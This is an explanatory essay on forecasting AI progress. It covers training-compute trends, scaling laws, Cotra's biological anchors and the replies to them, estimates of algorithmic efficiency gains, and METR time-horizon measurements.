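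OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in training compute would end soon. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated when that growth would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which Carey estimated had cost about $10 million, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion in about 3.7 to 4.6 years, roughly Amazon's or Google's yearly research budget at the time, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five to six years. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would delay these dates by only three or four years.

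Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also forecast that cost would break the trend.

### A back-test from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days equal 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months later. The table shows the 2018 trend and a two-year doubling extended over the same period.

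| | Doubling time | Growth over 93 months | Training compute in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 trend | 3.4 months | 170 million-fold | 2.8 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Grok 4, as estimated | 8 months | 3,100-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Two-year doubling | 24 months | 15-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The 2018 trend gives a figure about 55,000 times too high, while the two-year doubling gives one about 200 times too low. On a logarithmic scale, actual growth was only a third of the way from the slower forecast to the faster one. At Carey's rates, keeping to the 2018 trend would have required a single experiment costing $4 trillion to $70 trillion.

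The trend would eventually have become too expensive to sustain, but it ended well before the largest companies ran out of money. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) used in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That was only twice AlphaGo Zero's total, while the 2018 trend implied more than 500 times AlphaGo Zero's total by 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds and warned that the trend might end sooner, and it had already ended by the time Lohn and Musser wrote.

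The back-test also depends on its starting point. Compute grew 2.8-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is closer to Epoch AI's fivefold trend for frontier language models. Forecasters who started from AlphaGo Zero included about three years in which the training compute record hardly rose.

### Why more compute should help

Larger training runs matter to a forecast only if they produce better systems. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that they do. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Later, general methods that could use much more computation overtook those programs. He thought two such methods, search and learning, could keep improving with almost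 any amount of computation.

Sutton's explanation was that researchers plan as though their computing power were fixed, although falling costs increase it enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes. The essay gives no dates or rate of progress, so it supports a preference for certain methods more than a timetable. Its examples also overlap with those Hanson called a biased sample in 1998, and it doesn't discuss fields where extra computation failed to help. Language was a fairer test, because Hanson had doubted that hardware would determine the rate of progress in fields limited by how much knowledge programs contained.

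Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what extra compute does for language models. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported loss is the average. When they divided each compute budget well between model size and data, they found:

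L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but the returns diminish quickly. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

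L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third for too little training data. Epoch AI gives the fitted exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%.

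The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. Since training takes about 6ND operations, a model that is 1% larger must read about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the gain from the larger model exactly offsets the loss from the missing data:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.45, and a best amount of data proportional to C^0.55. Two other methods gave exponents very close to 0.5 for both, so with ten times the compute a developer should make the model and the data each about three times as large. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning rate schedule for all its models, which made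 shorter runs look less effective than they would have been with schedules matched to their length.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Someone forecasting from training compute alone would have predicted no improvement. Human forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

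### What the scaling laws leave out

Both formulas predict loss, not ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvement could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Their formula doesn't specify which tasks become possible at a given loss, so using it to predict when a machine could work as a scientist requires a further assumption.

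They also predicted where their law would fail. Under the law, data would grow so slowly with compute that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss would be lower than that much data could support. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, though they said their estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Grok 4's estimated training compute is nearly 600 times higher than that estimate, and models kept improving between those two levels. Hoffmann and colleagues had meanwhile recommended increasing data much faster as compute grew.

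The newer formula also becomes less accurate at long range. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind it, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the original series to test how well it extrapolates. The formula described the results well when fitted to the whole dataset, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that it remains unclear why loss follows a power law, so theory offers little help in deciding how far to trust the formula.

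The best split between model size and data for training does not necessarily produce the best product. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data, because it costs less to run.

### Cotra's biological anchors

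*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, combined estimates of the brain's computing power with forecasts of training compute. Her method has four inputs.

The first is the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so Cotra estimated it using several biological comparisons, or anchors. For some, she started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training a comparable model would need if its tasks took seconds, weeks or years to plan and carry out. Another anchor was the total computation that animal brains performed during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors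 and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Carey had used a simpler anchor of this kind, a brain simulation run for the 18 years of a human childhood. At his median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second, that takes 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. He thought a system trained with that much compute could match an 18-year-old's range of abilities if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's. But Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image and reason about physical space. Either the anchor is too low or the algorithms learn less efficiently than people do, and we can't determine which from the compute figure.

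The second input is algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute requirement each year. Cotra started from a study of image-recognition programs in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

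The third and fourth inputs, the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend, determine how much compute a developer can afford each year. Her model gives the probability that affordable compute exceeds the requirement by a given date. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled roughly 15% by 2036 and a median around 2050.

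Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson came close on prices and spending, but left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. In the table, the forecast for training compute follows from the other two. The last row shows how long a trillionfold increase would take at a constant rate, because Alexander describes the gap AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude.

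| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, yearly growth | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute, yearly growth | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years to grow a trillionfold | 22 | 12 |

Correcting only the compute forecast would shorten the wait from 22 years to 18, and correcting only algorithmic efficiency would shorten it to 13. Most of the error therefore came from algorithmic efficiency, the input Cotra had studied least. Using Epoch AI's fivefold growth for frontier language models instead of Crox's 3.6 would shorten the wait further.

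When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the basic method was sound, because 2030 fits current expectations. But those expectations come from people who have seen the same growth in compute, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. Cotra's growth rates can be checked now, but her estimate of the compute required for transformative AI can't be, because nobody has built it.

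In 2023, Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute requirement without using biology. Its model starts from the part of the loss that, under Hoffmann's formula, a larger model and more data can remove. The smaller this part, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If it is 0.01 per token, an ideal judge who begins with even odds needs about 220 tokens to become 90% sure (ln 9 / 0.01). Epoch AI assumed that human judges typically need about 53 times as much text as ideal ones, which raises the total to nearly 12,000 tokens. It then asked how much compute would make a model's work hard to distinguish from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper.

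The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084. This median was more than twenty years earlier than Cotra's because of a few more years of data and a different requirement. The new requirement is not obviously more reliable. The figure of 53 came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI called it perhaps the most subjective of its inputs. Text can also look like a scientific paper without containing a correct or new result.

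### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole method was flawed. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. A forecaster in 1900 could have known how much power engines produced without knowing when someone would work out how to build an aeroplane. In Alexander's paraphrase, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, Yudkowsky says that two years before the end someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AI 30 years away.

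Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he presented it as a way to set limits on the date. That is easier to defend than a precise forecast, since a new approach would make AI arrive sooner than the model predicts. But a limit in the 2050s does little to help someone choose between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2045.

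Yudkowsky made a related argument for earlier dates. He said that either existing methods would succeed quickly or, if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander considers this basically right, although he thinks existing methods sped up rather than being replaced. As of 2026, he sees no new approach large enough to count as the one Yudkowsky expected, and he considers the move to models that reason before answering too small. Whether he is right depends on how different a method must be to count as new, which neither of them defined in advance.

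*Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the required compute is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model and later wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replaced her anchors with his own estimates. This is a good reason to separate her framework from her anchors, but it doesn't show that his estimates are correct, since they have not been tested either.

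Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. If she had given that rate a wide range, as she did the compute requirement, her forecast would have put more probability on early dates. Alexander estimated that her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

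### Beyond the main training run

The forecasts from 2018 to 2023 mostly treated a model's training compute as a measure of its ability, but it has become a less accurate one. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training and from giving models more compute when they answer. This helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 while probably using less training compute. Larger initial training runs still help.

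One such technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts takes much of the compute, so the 6ND rule underestimates the total. This training also makes it worthwhile to use more compute on each answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of that. If the model works through 100,000 tokens before each answer, the total rises to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times the training compute. Two companies with identical training runs could therefore offer models with very different abilities, depending on how much compute each uses per question.

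The cost limit that Carey described still applies, but later than he expected. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. It expected maximum spending on one run to be between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, which was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, they will pass the lower figure in 2027 and the upper one in 2031. Once spending reaches the limit, training compute could grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands, unless developers spend a larger share of world output.

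Electricity could become a limit sooner. Using more chips requires a larger power supply, while running them for longer only uses more energy in total. Once runs stop getting longer, around 2027 by Epoch AI's estimate, the number of chips would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53) to keep training compute growing at the same pace. If each chip draws the same power, the supply to the largest run would have to double about every nine months, but power plants and grid connections usually take years to build.

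Data is another constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best use of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP is to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as much text as was used to train Chinchilla. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that amount in mid-2027. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030. They also note that developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, which suggests that the companies expect computing power to remain important.

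It is hard to tell whether the fivefold trend has continued through 2026. There are no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models released this year, so Grok 4, from July 2025, still has the largest published figure. The lack of a larger figure could mean that training runs have stopped growing, that developers have moved their compute to reinforcement learning and inference, or that they no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate training compute.

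## How much of AI progress comes from hardware and how much from better algorithms

Cotra's forecast of transformative AI was wrong mostly about algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure than chip prices. Often nobody has run the older method at the size needed for a comparison. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from under 2-fold to 60-fold.

### The AlexNet measurement

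In 2020, OpenAI suggested that better algorithms had yielded more than classical hardware gains on AI tasks with heavy investment. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute popular open-source programs needed to recognise images as accurately as AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019, the most efficient needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made each operation 11 times cheaper. Grace made a similar comparison in 2013 across six domains, including chess.

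These figures multiply, because 44 is the reduction in the number of operations and 11 is the reduction in the price of each one. Someone matching AlexNet in 2019 needed 1/44 as many operations and, if Moore's law held, paid 1/11 as much for each, so the total cost fell 484-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of that saving and hardware for 39%. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the paper behind OpenAI's post, also says that the two gains multiply and that neither is negligible.

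The 484-fold saving is calculated from OpenAI's assumption that the price of an operation halves every two years, not from observed prices. OpenAI noted that the actual trend had recently slowed. Grace reported in 2017 that the price was falling tenfold every twelve years. At that pace, operations would have become less than four times cheaper, the total saving would be about 165-fold, and algorithms would account for about three quarters of it.

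The comparison also leaves out how much compute developers bought. The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, far more than the 44-fold gain from algorithms. Better algorithms can therefore contribute more than cheaper chips but less than increased spending on compute.

OpenAI found faster gains in translation and game playing. The transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. A second version of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, surpassed the first three months later with 5 times less compute. A fivefold gain every three months would compound to 625-fold in a year, which is unrealistic. Developers often use a lot of compute to make something work at all and then quickly find ways to use less, so gains measured shortly after a breakthrough overstate the long-run rate.

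The method also understates progress because it measures only how much less computation people need to repeat an old result. The algorithms that first made the result possible may have reduced the computation needed from an infeasible amount to a merely large one, and no ratio captures that gain.

### Why later estimates differ

Epoch AI showed that the choice of performance target can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold. An old program can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer algorithms seem to save little. But it may never reach a hard target, however much compute it gets, and then algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

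"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fits a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition programs. It estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It divides the credit for progress using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. More compute and better algorithms each explained about 45% of progress, and more data about 10%.

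*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It modifies Hoffmann's scaling law so that each year of progress multiplies a model's effective parameters and training data by fixed factors. A newer model is then equivalent to a larger, older one trained on more data. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (90% interval: 2 to 22 months), a 2.8-fold gain per year (1.5 to 64).

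Even the central estimate depends on details of the fit. For the preferred model, it was 8.4 months in an earlier version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and 6.1 months in the later version.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their measured rate of algorithmic progress and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But no comparison in their data showed an algorithmic gain as large as 10,000-fold.

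They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also have better or worse algorithms, the fit attributes progress to the wrong factor. According to Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill calculated that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models instead of training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used only open models, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their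 figure as 3.22 for a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, compared with about 1.3 for hardware.

On those figures, algorithms account for over four fifths of the fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. Meanwhile, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

The agreement between two estimates near 3-fold is weak evidence that either is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats them as confirming each other, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that they measure different things. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to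 use, but someone must train the larger model first.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with a capability score that combines many tests. Their formula is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6.

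They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Taken separately, the families imply yearly gains by factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. A small change in k changes the result so much because the formula divides Δb by k inside an exponential. If extra compute appears to do little, the formula attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms.

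The fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least training compute, and includes improvements made after initial training. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that another model has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can, for example, use distillation. Epoch AI's essay describes DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

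| Study | What the study holds fixed | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | not given |
| Epoch AI | accuracy at recognising images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | accuracy at predicting text | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark score of open models, by running cost | 3× | 1.5–7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
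| MIRI, 2025 | ability that another model already had | 16–60× | as given |

Ho, who also wrote the newsletter essay, guesses 10-fold a year once later training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He says the guess might change from day to day. The catch-up figure is the least relevant to forecasts of frontier models, because distillation requires a model that already exists.

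Hardware gains can also be hard to separate from algorithmic ones. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, and buying more chips lowers this to 40% because the chips have to communicate more. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Insiders may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while outsiders record only the increase in chips. Multiplying that gain by the increase in chips counts the same improvement twice.

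### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. For example, they replaced the modern way of encoding word order with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

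Most changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that the transformer replaced in language modelling, but when the researchers combined the changes, the actual improvement was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying that by other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

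These experiments used small models. The researchers next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. The second curve describes a transformer with components from around 2017:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 / C^0.089

C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match it:

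gain = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1 / 0.067) × C^(0.089 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.328 / 13,000

| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 63× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 280× |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300× |

Every row describes the same algorithm, the transformer. Someone who trained only small models would consider it a useful improvement, while someone with a million times more compute would consider it revolutionary. If the curves are extended to lower compute, they cross at around 3 × 10¹² FLOP, below which the LSTM would do better.

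If compute grew fivefold a year and nobody invented a new algorithm, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still grow 1.7-fold a year. A researcher who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would record that growth as algorithmic progress, although only the amount of hardware had changed.

Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on model size and data also saves a larger share of compute as scale increases. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Developers following Kaplan's advice would have needed about a fifth more compute to get the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP, and about seven times as much at 10²³. This may help explain why the mistake in Kaplan's advice survived for two years, since it made little difference in the small experiments that could have exposed it.

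At the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper estimates a 352-fold gain from the transformer under Kaplan's advice, a further 3.7-fold gain from Hoffmann's correction, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in a decade.

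The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with ever more compute, the models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2-fold relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers could judge only from the second whether algorithms are still improving.

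The identity from the first section has compute growth and algorithmic growth as separate factors. It still holds, but cutting compute growth would also reduce algorithmic growth, because hardware helps researchers discover algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed as expensive as before, because researchers could not have afforded the necessary trial and error. This is plausible but hard to test. Researchers with little compute may also try an invention and discard it because it looks unimpressive at small scale.

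### Objections to the scale explanation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents can change it a lot. If the gap between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller, and the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho's 22,000. The researchers also admit that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, since the field has spent years tuning transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.

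Older data can't show whether algorithmic progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few inventions that grew more valuable. In Ho's 2024 study, models whose scaling exponents change over time predicted held-out results about as well as models with fixed exponents.

Better training data could also account for much of the progress. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

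Better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold, well below the product of the separate gains (44-fold). The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, which is also below Ho's figure of about 3-fold a year.

These were small models, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones can learn from worse text. They also think better training recipes mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, which a test of small models can't show. If so, algorithms contributed to AI progress partly by letting developers use more hardware.

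Epoch AI's essay makes the more recent observation that AI abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this improvement, but gains from scale cannot easily explain it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, but it cites an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute, although these models cost more to run.

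*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* cites Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post's breakdown of this fall is a guess: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering optimisations and 8-fold from better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would account for 28% of the fall.

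Scale dependence is well supported as a general effect, since the exponents differ clearly within the measured range, but the claim that it explains 88% of the progress is much less certain.

### Comparing capability with hardware

All of these studies express progress in units of compute. Comparing AI's abilities with hardware requires a separate measure, such as the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, usually reports it at a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled every 7 months, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, report. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives faster rates for more recent periods:

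| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

In March 2026, METR corrected its time horizon calculation, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even after the correction, the time horizon has grown faster than chip price-performance in every window. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months. The time horizon grew more slowly than that over the whole period but faster in the recent data, so the result of this comparison depends on the window chosen.

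In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Without more long tasks, the data can't show whether the recent pace has continued.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can replace those that models have mastered. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the following formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

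score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Some models were tested on several benchmarks, which links the benchmarks and lets the method compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit, because its predictions stay the same if we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every a. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its a to 1, and Epoch AI then rescales the results for its published index.

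The paper's capability scale has an arbitrary zero, so percentage differences between its scores are meaningless. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is about 66% higher. If the zero had been one unit lower, the scores would be 2.60 and 3.65, and the difference would be 40%. Transistor counts can be compared this way because they have a true zero: a chip with no transistors. Since a doubling of the capability score has no such meaning, nobody can check whether capability doubles every two years.

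This problem doesn't affect relative changes in pace, because shifting or stretching the scale leaves the ratio between two slopes unchanged. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. This is only moderate evidence of a real acceleration, because their method also detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

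Whether AI progress looks exponential, as hardware progress does, depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The paper relates capability (C) to time horizon with a fitted formula, time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the same models, a steady rise of 0.55 capability units a year, the long-run pace, implies a time horizon that grows exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 each year.

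Task length has a true zero, but doubling it from one minute to two may require very different improvements than doubling it from one month to two.

### What if compute growth slows?

A better test of hardware's importance is to ask what would happen with less of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built a model of this for the time horizon. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute:

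growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

These growth rates are logarithmic. The number γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. A higher λ means experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

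Whitfill and colleagues give hardware a much larger role than the usual accounting does. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute. But in their model, algorithms improve only because experimental compute grows, so progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing.

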